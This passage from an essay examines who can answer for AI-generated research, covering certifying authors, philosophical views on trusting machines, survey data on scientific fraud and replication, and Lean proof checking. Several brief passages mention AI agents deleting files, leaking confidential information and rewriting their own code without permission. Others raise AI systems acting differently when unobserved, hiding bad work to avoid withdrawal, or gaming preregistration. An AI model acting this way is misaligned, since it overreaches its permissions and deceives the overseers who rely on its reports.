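That advice makes sense for an ordinary journal article, because publication suggests that someone has found the work sound. It is less convincing as a rule about whether to release work at all. Hansen's team could find the mismatch only because OpenAI had released both the paper and the code. Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct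 before releasing it, and until then nobody outside can find a mistake in it. A company could let outsiders check the work without implying that it is sound by releasing it with a clear statement that no person has yet vouched for it.

### Certifying authors

Brian Earp, a bioethicist at the National University of Singapore, thinks the concept of authorship may have to change. He suggested that a paper generated by AI should have at least one human "certifying author", who would verify the final results. This would solve the problem of papers that have no eligible author. The certifying author would not have to pretend to have had the ideas or done the analysis, and readers would know whom to ask.

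The proposal depends on finding people who are able and willing to certify. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical problems. The group examining the result was very well qualified and included Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped formulate the hypothesis. Yet according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, a Czech report, the group stressed in an open letter that taking part did not mean certifying the result. One member, Ryan Williams of MIT, said they were unpaid and had signed no confidentiality agreement.

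Their caution was sensible, because readers can easily mistake experts' presence for their approval. The day before the announcement, the independent panel of mathematicians had advised AI companies not to choose in advance who receives a result and presents it to others, warning that this leads to unequal access, biased selection and "borrowed reputation". A company that borrows an expert's reputation this way gets some of the benefit of her signature before she has checked anything.

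### What a signature tells the reader

When readers can't tell who checked a paper before signing it, careless signers make careful signers' signatures less informative. Suppose 80 of 100 AI-generated papers are sound. A careful signer approves all of these and catches 18 of the 20 bad ones, so about 98 per cent of the papers he signs are sound. A signer who reads nothing approves all 100, so 80 per cent of the papers he signs are sound, the same share as before he signed. If each signer handles half the papers and a reader can't tell which of them signed a given paper, she can expect about 88 per cent of the signed papers to be sound.

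Punishing people who sign bad papers might make careless signers check them. It has much less effect on signers who couldn't recognize a bad paper however hard they tried. They can refuse to sign, or hire someone who understands the work, but fear of punishment doesn't help them find the error in a proof they can't follow. Their signatures still give readers someone to complain to, but are no better evidence that a theorem is true than what the signers know about it.

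Even a signer who is capable of checking the work may not have time to do it. If a mathematician needed one week for each of OpenAI's 700 or so papers, checking them all would take her more than 13 years. The model spent an average of about three hours on each problem. Resnik and colleagues consider the objection that close human oversight defeats the purpose of using autonomous agents. They reply that researchers should not sacrifice accountability and rigour for efficiency, and that AI agents have already deleted files, shared confidential information and rewritten their own code without permission. They accept, however, that some routine work, such as molecular screening, may eventually need less supervision. But the laboratory gains little from the agent if people must check everything as slowly as they would have done it themselves, and if they check much less, they are vouching for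 work they don't know to be sound.

Delegation may also make supervisors worse at supervising. Resnik and colleagues mention loss of skills as a possible effect of heavy AI use. An ornithologist who has let a classifier label his photographs for ten years may still be willing to certify its results, but he may have become worse at telling young gulls apart.

An institution can sometimes avoid these limits by answering for a collection of results instead of each one. Suppose a laboratory has 700 AI-generated papers, and experts check 70 chosen at random and find 7 unsound. The laboratory can honestly report that about 10 per cent of the papers are probably unsound, and it can defend how it chose and checked the sample. It cannot say which of the other 630 are unsound, so it should not sign them individually. The error rate may be enough for someone deciding whether to fund more work with the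 system, but not for an engineer who wants to use one of the theorems.

People can also make their signatures more informative by saying what they checked. An employee who signs the deception report could state that he read all 12 flagged conversations and a random 300 of the other 988, and that he didn't examine how the grader works. He can answer for that statement because it is about his own work. A mathematician could certify that a formal proof passed the checker and that its final line states the theorem people care about, but decline to certify the accompanying paper. Such a certificate would have been accurate for a Navier–Stokes solution like the one Hansen thinks the code contains, and readers would have learned from it that nobody had yet compared the code with the text.

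## The view that the AI system could itself be accountable

If the grader could answer for its own work, no employee would have to sign for it. The usual view is that current AI systems cannot do this. But some philosophers hold that people can trust a machine, or a person and a machine together, and researchers at Google have described the properties an AI system would need to deserve trust.

### Anger at a car that won't start

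A driver whose car won't start is often angry with the car. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, argues that if she had only predicted that the car would start, its failure should leave her puzzled or curious, as other wrong predictions do. He thinks she is angry because she felt entitled to have it start. On his "entitlement account", people trust a thing when they are willing to stake something they value on its performance, and think both that it is worth relying on and that they are entitled to rely on it.

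The entitlement comes mainly from what the thing is for. Coins are for spending, so a gambler may well be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine won't accept, but he has no grounds for being angry with one that lands tails when he bet on heads.

The driver relies on the ignition firing, and no employee of the manufacturer fires it, so Nickel rejects the suggestion that she really trusts the manufacturer. The driver may also blame the engineers for a bad design, but that is a separate attitude. Nickel's point applies even more strongly to an AI grader, since its developers have probably never seen the transcripts it grades.

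Nickel's entitlement is not a right against the car, however. The car has no duty to start, so the driver can't accuse it of wronging her. His account therefore explains trust in machines without treating them as accountable. He looks to people for what would justify such trust. Users need evidence that the designer will suffer for failure, such as through a fine or lost reputation, or that independent parties have staked their own reputations on the product. A year earlier, Nickel and two colleagues had concluded in *Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?* that accounts of trustworthiness based on motives don't straightforwardly apply even to intelligent systems.

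Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, call a similar attitude "quasi-trust". According to Koskinen, they hold that someone using an instrument can believe it ought to work, not merely expect that it will, but that this is not moral trust. Like Nguyen's unquestioning trust, quasi-trust leaves open whether the user is justified in relying on the instrument. A gull team's anger when its classifier fails doesn't mean that it had better evidence beforehand than a team that isn't angry.

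### Tool or research partner

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, are more demanding. They write about systems that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and change what people and other systems believe. To be trustworthy, such a system must be competent, which means knowing its field, keeping up as the facts change, and judging whether information from other AI systems is sound. Its claims must be falsifiable, so that others can show them to be wrong if they are. If asked, it should explain how it reached a conclusion, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would make the conclusion no longer hold. It must also behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by avoiding false statements, admitting what it doesn't know, and revising its views.

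They take the functionalist position that a system that reliably behaves this way does the job of a virtuous person, whatever its inner states. This makes the requirements testable, although a system that passes might still behave differently when nobody is checking.

Marchal and colleagues note that institutions support the credibility of human experts by rewarding truthfulness and penalizing dishonesty. For AI systems, they propose requiring verifiable credentials, standardized logs, and public processes for correcting errors and retracting false outputs. None of these requirements gives a system anything to lose, and they would mostly help people hold one another to account for what the systems do.

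*Foundation models for research* (Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven, 2025) asks whether scientists should think of foundation models, which developers train on large bodies of data for use in many tasks, as tools or as research partners. The paper finds that these models are unlike most tools. A biologist who searches a protein database can trace every result to the record it came from, and from there to an experiment. If she asks a model trained on that database the same question, she often can't tell which records shaped the answer. The model also accepts such varied questions that its success on one kind is weak evidence of how well it will answer another.

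Bruynseels and colleagues don't consider the model a partner, because it can have neither goodwill nor commitments. They recommend "thick" reliance instead. A driver who relies on her car's sensors to warn her before she hits a pedestrian expects the car not only to run but also to be designed with safety in mind. Similarly, a scientist can expect an AI system to follow the accepted procedures of her field. Bruynseels and colleagues reserve trust for people and organizations so that it stays clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

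They complicate the argument by allowing a thin kind of trust in companies, which have no feelings either, because a company can make commitments and change course when people object. An AI system can also state what it will do and respond to objections, so its lack of feelings can't be what rules out this kind of trust. A better explanation is that people inside a company can act on its commitments and outsiders can sue it for breaking them, whereas an AI system's apparent commitments depend on what its developers choose to do with it.

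*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) goes further and argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong. A mathematician who runs an AI-written formal proof through a proof checker has good reason to believe the theorem, even if the company that released the proof disowns it. She depends on the people who built the checker, but they have accepted no responsibility for this proof.

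### A scientist and a machine as one agent

Some philosophers think that tools can become part of a person's thinking, as when someone uses paper to do a long division she could not do in her head. If a scientist and her AI system formed a single agent in this way, the scientist might supply the accountability that the system lacks.

Ronald Giere described how people and equipment work together on the Hubble telescope, but denied that they form a single agent, because he thought agency was closely connected with intention, responsibility and consciousness. His view works as long as it is somebody's job to understand each instrument. Koskinen argues that an opaque classifier becomes a "quasi-agent", which scientists depend on as they would on a colleague but can't hold responsible.

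Palermos and Pritchard allow that a person and an instrument can form one agent, but only if the person can respond when the instrument goes wrong. The person need not watch it all the time. Koskinen thinks that being able to respond requires understanding how the whole system works, so a scientist using an opaque classifier fails the condition.

Andy Clark drops the condition, arguing that people don't monitor their own memories before using them and that an instrument that needs monitoring is still outside equipment. On this view, an opaque classifier might count as part of the scientist's mind. But Clark also expects people to take care when they first adopt a tool, and Koskinen doubts that anyone can take enough care with a tool that nobody fully understands. Clark and David Chalmers had also required users to accept a tool's output more or less automatically, and researchers who keep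 attacking their own classifiers to find weaknesses don't do that. Researchers also trust memory less than people do in everyday life. Historians, for example, question recollections because they know how often they are wrong.

Koskinen concludes that none of the three accounts fits both current practice and the necessary trust view. The accounts by Giere and by Palermos and Pritchard fit the view but not the use of opaque AI. Clark's account might fit the practice, but it leaves colleagues with no one who can explain how the combined agent reached its result.

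She may be requiring more than Palermos and Pritchard's view does. The gull team could mix 200 photographs of young gulls with known labels into each day's batch. If the classifier's accuracy on them fell from 95 to 80 per cent, the team would see about 40 errors instead of 10 and would probably notice that day, without knowing how the classifier works. The check could reveal only faults that affect the kinds of photograph the team thought to include. And the ecologist would be accountable for ignoring the warning, so the combined agent adds nobody new to hold to account.

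### Whose reasons they are

To be accountable itself, an AI system has to answer for its reasons, bear consequences and correct its errors. It can at least reply when someone asks for reasons. Bruynseels and colleagues allow that an AI system has good reasons in a sense if its reasoning is clear, follows accepted procedures and rests on facts that others can check. Such reasons can support a belief no matter who gives them. But someone who answers for a judgement has to give her own reasons, the ones that led her to the judgement and that she will stand by in the next case.

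It is often uncertain whether a system's stated reasoning led to its verdict, but a laboratory can test more directly whether the system's verdicts are consistent with that reasoning. Suppose a grader flags a conversation and gives as its reason that the model falsely claimed to have saved a file. If the laboratory finds ten other conversations with the same false claim and the grader flagged only six, the stated reason does not govern its verdicts. Or if the grader's explanation is that it would have passed the conversation had the model admitted the mistake, the laboratory can add an admission to the transcript and run the grader again.

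People fail such tests too, but as Peters noted, they can hold themselves to an explanation afterwards. The laboratory can write the grader's explanation into its instructions for later runs, but then the laboratory is holding the grader to it. If someone questions the grader a week later in a new session, it may not remember the case and may have to read the transcript, much like a new employee defending a predecessor's decision.

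### What a system has to lose

A laboratory can retrain a bad AI grader or stop using it, but retraining after an error is more like recalibrating a scale than penalizing a person. A penalty can make a person careful before anything has gone wrong, because he can foresee losing his job and wants to keep it.

Training can prevent some of the misconduct that a penalty would deter. Developers often train systems with a numerical reward for good behaviour, and Marchal and colleagues suggest reducing it when a system reaches its goal by misleading a person or another system. The system may then learn not to mislead, whether or not it minds the penalty. But what it learns may not carry over to situations unlike those in its training, whereas an ornithologist who fears for his job will also avoid ways of cheating that nobody has punished yet.

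Withdrawing bad systems also works even if the systems have no motives. Suppose a laboratory tests graders on 100 transcripts with known grades and keeps those that make no more than three errors. A grader that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has about a 98 per cent chance of passing, while one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance. The laboratory ends up with good graders, much as a hospital that throws out inaccurate thermometers ends up with good ones.

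If a system did want to avoid being withdrawn, it would have a motive both to do good work and to hide bad work. Staff who can be dismissed have the same motives, which is why their employers still need audits.

Another problem is deciding what to penalize. Suppose the laboratory divides its 1,000 transcripts among 50 copies of the grader, and one copy skips the second half of each conversation. Deleting that copy achieves nothing, because it would have stopped running anyway and the other 49 came from the same training. Retraining the model changes every future copy, although 49 of the 50 graded properly. And if the developer has since released a new version, the laboratory can penalize only a system that never saw these transcripts.

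When a human grader does poor work, the same person remembers doing it, suffers the damage to their reputation, and loses the job. With an AI grader, one copy does the work, the record of it is kept in a log, the damage to reputation falls on the product's name, and a later version is retrained.

The credentials that Marchal and colleagues propose would help, because they could record which version of a model produced a result. Suppose people have checked 300 grades from each of two versions and found no errors by the old one and nine by the new one. The error rate is 1.5 per cent for the two versions combined under their shared product name, but 3 per cent for the new version, which is now in use. The laboratory could use the credentials to identify which version to stop using, but they would not give that version a reason to be careful.

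### Who sees that errors get corrected

An AI system can often correct a mistake once someone points it out, but it is harder to tell whether a complaint is right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 grades are wrong, and critics dispute 100 grades, including all 10 wrong ones. A grader that accepts every complaint corrects those 10 grades but changes 90 that were already right.

Someone also has to bring the complaint to the system. A tax adviser who hears that a return was wrong knows it is his job to amend it. An AI agent that wrote a paper last year may no longer be running when a reader finds the missing photographs. Its developers could have another agent read correspondence about the paper every month and publish corrections, but if that agent stopped working, a person would have to notice.

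Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two trustworthy systems disagree, a third could examine their logs and decide between them. This might resolve many disputes faster than people could. But if all three have learned the same mistake from similar data, the first two will agree and nobody will call in the third.

### What future systems might have

Some of these shortcomings belong only to current systems. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2018) listed differences between human and machine assertion, including that machines speak from a script and only in restricted contexts. Language models have since largely removed that difference. Developers could also give a system a lasting memory, keep only one copy in service, and make it responsible for following up complaints. They could even give it money to forfeit for bad work. These restrictions would be a drawback in a grader, because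 the laboratory could not copy it or easily replace it with a better version.

Engineering alone may not settle whether the forfeit would matter to the system. Bruynseels and colleagues say that AI agents lack emotions, mental states and free will, and Giere tied responsibility to consciousness. If accountability requires consciousness and no machine can be conscious, no AI system could ever be accountable. Both claims are disputed. Functionalists would say that a system has a motive if one of its states functions as a motive does, and Karen Jones explicitly allowed for trust in artificial agents. Even if current systems are observed to lack something accountability requires, that can't show that every future system will lack it too.

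If a future system cared about what happened to it, people could also treat it unjustly. A laboratory that withdrew it because another copy made an error would be punishing it for something it hadn't done.

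## Whether accountability makes human research reliable

Anyone who wants an accountable person behind a piece of research assumes that accountability makes human research more believable. It could do so in several ways. Fear of the consequences may keep the statistician on the gull team from inventing counts, and fear of embarrassment may lead him to rerun his code before publication. Readers can ask him why he left out the foggy photographs, and journals and colleagues can refuse to work with him if he cheats repeatedly. There is evidence on most of these claims about how people behave.

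### The price of a fabricated result

Suppose an author would gain 10 from fabricating a result and lose 100 if he were caught. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, his expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. He comes out 5 ahead on average, so the penalty doesn't deter him, although it is ten times the gain. It deters him only if the chance of detection rises above 10 per cent or the loss rises above 200. A researcher whose contract is about to end may have less to lose. If she would lose only 40, the chance of detection has to exceed 25 per cent to deter her.

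Most researchers presumably never make this calculation, and many wouldn't fabricate data however unlikely they were to be caught. But for those who might, ending a career is already close to the harshest penalty a university can impose, so it can usually deter them more only by detecting more fraud.

The real chance of detection may be well below 5 per cent. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, cites two estimates based on cases that the American government confirmed: one fraud per 10,000 scientists and one per 100,000. But in the surveys he pooled, about 2 per cent of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once, which is 200 times the higher estimate. The comparison is rough, since universities and journals may handle cases that the government never confirms.

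Colleagues often notice misconduct without stopping it. About 14 per cent of scientists in Fanelli's pooled surveys knew of a colleague who had falsified data, though several of them may have had the same person in mind. In the five surveys that covered what happened next, someone had taken action in only about half of the cases.

### What researchers admit

Fanelli thinks his 2 per cent is an underestimate, because people who have falsified data are reluctant to admit it even anonymously. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) tried to overcome that reluctance in a national survey of Dutch academics, reported in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. They used randomized response, which hides what any individual's answer means. In one version, each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads,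 and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 540 of 1,000 people say yes, the coin accounts for about 500 of them. The other 40 come from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 8 per cent, but nobody can tell who the 40 are.

Of the 6,813 researchers who completed the Dutch survey, an estimated 8.3 per cent had fabricated or falsified something in the previous three years. Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues (2021), in *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, found that only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of 7,291 respondents admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A difference in honesty is unlikely to explain the whole of this nearly thirtyfold gap. The Dutch technique may have drawn out more admissions, although in one survey of economists that Fanelli reviewed, it produced no more than direct questions did. Fewer than a quarter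 of the researchers approached in Norway replied, and the response rate was similar at the Dutch institutions for which it could be calculated, so either figure could have been very different if everyone had replied.

These percentages are also shares of researchers, not of papers. If every Dutch researcher wrote six papers in three years and each of the guilty ones falsified one, about 1.4 per cent of the papers would be affected. A reader who knew nothing else would then have good reason to believe that a given paper's data were not made up.

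Lesser faults are much more common. In the Dutch survey, 51 per cent of respondents said they frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices. For example, 17.5 per cent often left valid negative results unpublished, and 17 per cent often said too little about the flaws in their studies. *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity* (Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa, 2026) reports that researchers at Portuguese universities admitted to questionable practices they did not consider serious. Fear of punishment is unlikely to prevent practices that researchers and their colleagues do not regard as offences.

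The Dutch results on detection fit this explanation. Researchers who thought reviewers were more likely to notice questionable practices were less likely to admit to fabrication or falsification, with the odds 38 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in that expectation. Deterrence would produce this pattern, but the causation could also run the other way, since researchers who get invented data past reviewers learn how little reviewers notice. Expecting reviewers to notice made no difference to how often researchers engaged in the questionable practices themselves. Expecting collaborators to notice made no difference to either kind of behaviour, which counts against the idea that accountability between colleagues keeps research honest.

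Being answerable to an employer can make research worse if the employer judges researchers by how many papers they publish. Gopalakrishna and colleagues found that the odds of frequently engaging in questionable research practices were 22 per cent higher for each standard deviation of extra publication pressure. A researcher who is accountable for how much she publishes has a reason to hide a study's weaknesses.

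### Honest work that does not hold up

Even at the Dutch rate, fabrication is too rare to explain how often published findings fail when other researchers retest them. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where possible. Statistically significant results appeared in 97 per cent of the original studies and 36 per cent of the repetitions. The effects in the repetitions were on average half as large as those in the originals.

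A newer and broader project had a somewhat better result. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant effect of the same pattern. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The replication rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across thirteen definitions of success, so the 49 per cent figure depends heavily on the definition. The replicators also chose only positive results and could attempt only studies they had the resources and expertise for. A finding may fail to replicate because the new study was poorly designed or differed from the old one in a way that mattered, so these failures don't show that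 half of the original papers were wrong.

Economists and political scientists have studied the narrower question of whether published numbers follow from the published data. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reproduced more than 85 per cent of claims by rerunning the original analyses. When they varied the analysis in reasonable ways, 72 per cent of the significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. The abstract of an earlier version, included in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024), reports coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages. Rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty number, so a claim can be reproducible and still contain an error that its authors had good reason to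 look for.

Accountability therefore seems to support some claims better than others. When the statistician says that he ran a certain analysis on certain data, he is probably telling the truth, and the analysis will probably give the number he reported. When he concludes that something is true of people or gulls in general, his accountability gives readers much less reason to believe it, because he may have done everything he said and still have been misled by a small sample.

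Knowing who the authors are doesn't help much either in predicting whether a result will hold up. The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than the characteristics of the teams did, and Brodeur and colleagues found no correlation between robustness and author characteristics. But all these authors were accountable to some degree, so comparing them can't show how reliable their research would have been without accountability.

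### After a retraction

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws the paper publicly and usually explains why. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, followed 14,579 researchers who had papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 46 per cent had stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Many young researchers leave science anyway, so Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of the researchers who had retractions with similar researchers who had none. Those with retractions still left earlier, and the difference was larger for cases that received more public attention.

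The penalty is uneven, however. Newcomers were much more likely than established researchers to leave publishing around the time of a retraction. Almost two-thirds of the retracted papers received no attention online or in the news. Authors who stayed in publishing kept and gained more collaborators than their matched counterparts, though these collaborators were generally less senior and less productive. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) found in *The Reverse Matthew Effect* that a retraction barely reduced citations to the earlier work of eminent co-authors, while less eminent co-authors lost many, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. The senior member of a team, who is often best placed to insist on checking the data, therefore has the least to fear from not doing so.

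Memon and colleagues left out authors with several retractions, whom a research community would most want to exclude. Grey and Bolland studied 100 such authors in biomedicine. Their output fell rapidly after the first retraction, and four years later fewer than half were still publishing at least one paper a year. So the community does seem to exclude these authors, though not all of them.

Excluding authors who publish unsound work protects readers more when a few people produce most of it. Suppose 100 authors write ten papers each and 50 of the 1,000 papers are unsound. Journals that excluded authors after their first unsound paper would spare readers 45 of the 50 if five authors wrote them all, but none if 50 authors wrote one each. Fanelli notes that people guilty of misconduct have usually committed it more than once, so exclusion makes sense for fraud. It can't do much about findings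 that fail to replicate, which are far too common to come from a few authors.

Penalties can also discourage corrections. Suppose an author finds an honest mistake in her own published paper. If she reports it, she loses 20 points of reputation. If she keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone else finds it and she loses 100, so her expected loss is only 5. A community that wants authors to correct their errors has to keep the penalty for doing so small, for instance by crediting authors who correct their own work. EASE's *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) mentions responsible authors correcting honest errors as one cause of retractions, so a retraction is not always a disgrace. This matters because 3.3 per cent of the most highly cited scientists have at least one retraction.

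### Whether scientists should believe one another

In the forthcoming *Reasonable Doubt*, Machery and John Doris examine whether scientists are justified in trusting one another. Machery links that work to "scientific agnosticism", the advice that scientists should suspend judgement about what other scientists assert. He notes that investigations of scientific fraud found that collaborators had rarely checked the fraudsters' data.

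The replication results give reason to suspend judgement about a single surprising finding in the social sciences. They give much less reason to suspend judgement about whether a colleague collected the data she says she did. Researchers who doubted that too would have to repeat nearly everything, and the surveys suggest they would usually find that their colleague had told the truth.

So accountability is not enough to make research reliable. It may still help, but nobody has measured how reliable the same research would be without it. That would require a comparison with similar scientists who have nothing to lose by cheating, and there is no such group.

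In two older surveys of young researchers in California, more respondents said they were willing to manipulate data than said they had done so. In San Francisco, 3.4 per cent of postdoctoral fellows said they had modified data, but 17 per cent said they were willing to select or omit data to improve their results. In San Diego, 4.9 per cent of research trainees said they had modified results, while 81 per cent said they would cherry-pick, leave out or invent data if it got them a grant or a publication. Fanelli interprets such gaps as a sign that people under-report what they have done. But fear of the consequences may have stopped some of those who were willing, in which case accountability prevents a good deal of misconduct. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

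If AI-written papers in some field replicated 60 per cent of the time and human papers 49 per cent, a reader who knew nothing else about two papers, one of each kind, would have more reason to believe the AI-written one, even though nobody would be accountable if it was wrong. But if nobody has measured the AI system's replication rate, the fact that human papers often fail to replicate is no evidence that AI-written papers fail less often.

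### What could take its place

Random checks can provide much of the deterrence against fabrication. Suppose a journal audits one paper in ten and an audit exposes four out of five fabrications. The chance of catching the author in the earlier example then rises from 5 per cent to about 12.6 per cent. His expected loss rises to 12.6, more than the 10 he would gain. The US Food and Drug Administration ran routine audits of clinical data between 1977 and 1990. According to Fanelli, these audits found flaws in 10 to 20 per cent of studies and led to 2 per cent of investigators being judged guilty of serious misconduct, a far higher rate than the government's confirmed cases would suggest. An AI system may have no career to lose, but audits still find its errors and measure how common they are.

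Preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan before they see the data, makes it harder to try eight analyses and report only the one that worked. The Dutch survey team went further by having a market research company collect the answers and hand them over only after the team had registered its full analysis plan. If the company kept to this arrangement, readers don't have to take the team's word that the plan came first. Withholding the data until the plan is registered would be even more useful with an AI system, which could otherwise run all eight analyses in minutes and then register the successful one as its plan.

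Open data and code let readers answer some of their own questions. An economist who suspects a coding error can look for it without writing to the author. But published data can be fabricated, and readers may never examine them. Brodeur and colleagues found no correlation between robustness and data availability, so publishing data does not seem to make results more robust by itself.

A researcher's own knowledge of how the work was done is harder to replace. If an analysis has 40 steps and one contains an error, an auditor who checks four at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A statistician who rushed that step knows where to look, and accountability gives him a reason to go back and check it. An AI system could flag the steps it is least sure of, but someone would first have to test whether its errors tend to be in those steps.

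Unrecorded decisions are also hard to explain without the author. If asked why 200 photographs from one morning are missing, the ecologist may remember that a camera had slipped. Human authors can't always help, since 14.5 per cent of the Dutch respondents said they frequently kept inadequate notes of their research. But if an AI agent dropped the photographs and didn't record why, nobody may ever have known the reason.

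## What can be checked without trusting the producer

Readers need an author's explanation less when they can check the work themselves. Someone who goes through a long division and finds every step correct doesn't need to know whether an honest person wrote it. If all research could be checked this way, neither the producer's character nor an AI system's lack of a reputation or career to lose would matter. Mathematical proof comes closest, because a computer can now check every step.

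### What a proof checker checks

In Lean, the formal language of many of OpenAI's proofs, people and AI systems write mathematics as code. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```
theorem cubes (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    x^2*y + x*y^2 ≤ x^3 + y^3 := by
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg (add_nonneg hx hy) (sq_nonneg (x - y))]
```

The text before `:=` states the theorem. It introduces two real numbers, x and y, assumes that neither is negative (`hx` and `hy`), and gives the inequality. The proof comes after `:=`. It starts from the fact that (x + y)(x − y)² cannot be negative, and `nlinarith`, a program that searches for proofs of inequalities, derives the inequality from that. The inequality follows because the product expands to x³ + y³ − x²y − xy².

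The search program may have bugs, and the AI system that wrote the hint may be unreliable, but neither fault can easily produce a false theorem. The search program has to turn the hint into a complete proof with every step spelled out, and a small separate program called the kernel then checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is.

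A reader still has to check that the author left nothing unproved. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. It treats the gap as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, and according to Lean's documentation this axiom can prove anything. Lean's editor marks a proved theorem with two blue ticks, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the ticks appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier result that contains a `sorry`. A reader can find such gaps by having Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard, and any others need an explanation. Rute (2025) argued on a Lean forum that a stricter checking tool shouldn't rely on this listing command, because it is interface code and may have bugs.

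The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system to mislead people. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, checks it again with Lean's kernel, an independently written checker or both, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file.

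Even then, the manual assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its isolated environment work, and that no bug affects all the checkers at once. People can test these assumptions once and rely on the results for thousands of proofs. The manual also assumes that whoever wrote the statement made no mistake, which someone has to check for every theorem.

### A correct proof of a weaker theorem

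Suppose an AI-written paper claims that x²y + xy² ≤ x³ + y³ for all real numbers and cites the Lean proof above. The kernel accepts the proof, but the claim is false. If x is −1 and y is 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is −1. The code proves the inequality only for numbers that are not negative. In a file of several thousand lines, a reader could easily miss the two short assumptions that impose this restriction, and rechecking the proof wouldn't reveal the problem because the proof is valid.

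If the author assumes that x is both greater and less than zero, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about x, since anything follows from a contradiction. Definitions can also mislead. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 2 − 3 is 0 there, and a formula that uses subtraction may not mean what it means on paper.

People make such mistakes without trying to deceive anyone. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined the formal versions of problems in a widely used test set and found some that covered only non-negative numbers or added helpful assumptions, and 16 that nobody could prove as written. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection run by Google DeepMind and others that contains 7,559 formal statements. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, yet contributors have had to correct 291 faulty statements. Some faults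 arose in translation, some came from conventions that the original left unstated, and others were errors in the original.

In November 2025, Nguyễn told a Lean forum that an AI system called Aristotle had proved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online catalogue (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that before anyone got excited, somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right. The statement included an unintended extra assumption, but the proof never used it. More seriously, Erdős had left out a condition in two of the three papers where he stated the problem, and without that condition the problem follows from a known result. Aristotle had proved this easy version, so its proof was valid but the hard problem was still open.

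*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that when DeepMind had 200 AI-generated solutions to Erdős problems assessed, only 6.5 per cent were "meaningfully correct". The paper argues that a Lean proof without `sorry` closes this gap, but requiring one would exclude only solutions with faulty arguments, not valid proofs of something Erdős didn't mean to ask.

Developers can tell an AI system not to do this. The instructions in *AIProver* (2026), which translates research mathematics into Lean, forbid the model to weaken a statement or add assumptions that make it trivial. But a system may not follow its instructions, so it is safer if someone else writes the statement before the system starts work. The *Formal Conjectures* collection already has such statements for many open problems. The Lean code OpenAI released with its Navier–Stokes solution used the collection's statement with only minor changes,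 such as notation. Readers therefore didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the code proves, even though the code didn't correspond to the written proof.

A formal proof doesn't show that the prose accompanying it is correct. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) began with a proof drafted by ChatGPT. The proof needed a function that never sends two different inputs to the same output, but the function in the draft sometimes did. The authors realised this only after Aristotle had produced a complete formal proof, and they had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics to find out that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. The theorem was correct, but anyone relying on the draft would have learned a wrong argument. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) supplies a written version of another AI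 proof, which had existed in finished form only as Lean code.

### Rerunning a calculation

Rerunning the code on the same data is the closest equivalent to a proof checker for a calculation. If the gull paper reports a decline of 12 per cent and a rerun gives 12 per cent, readers know that the code and data produce that number. The rerun doesn't show that the photographs are genuine or that the code does what the paper describes. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) points out that AI-written code may run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm. The result would then correctly answer a different question, much like the theorem about cubes.

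The code also has to run on someone else's computer. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) tested whether AI-generated projects run on a clean system with only the software and instructions the AI specified, and found severe gaps.

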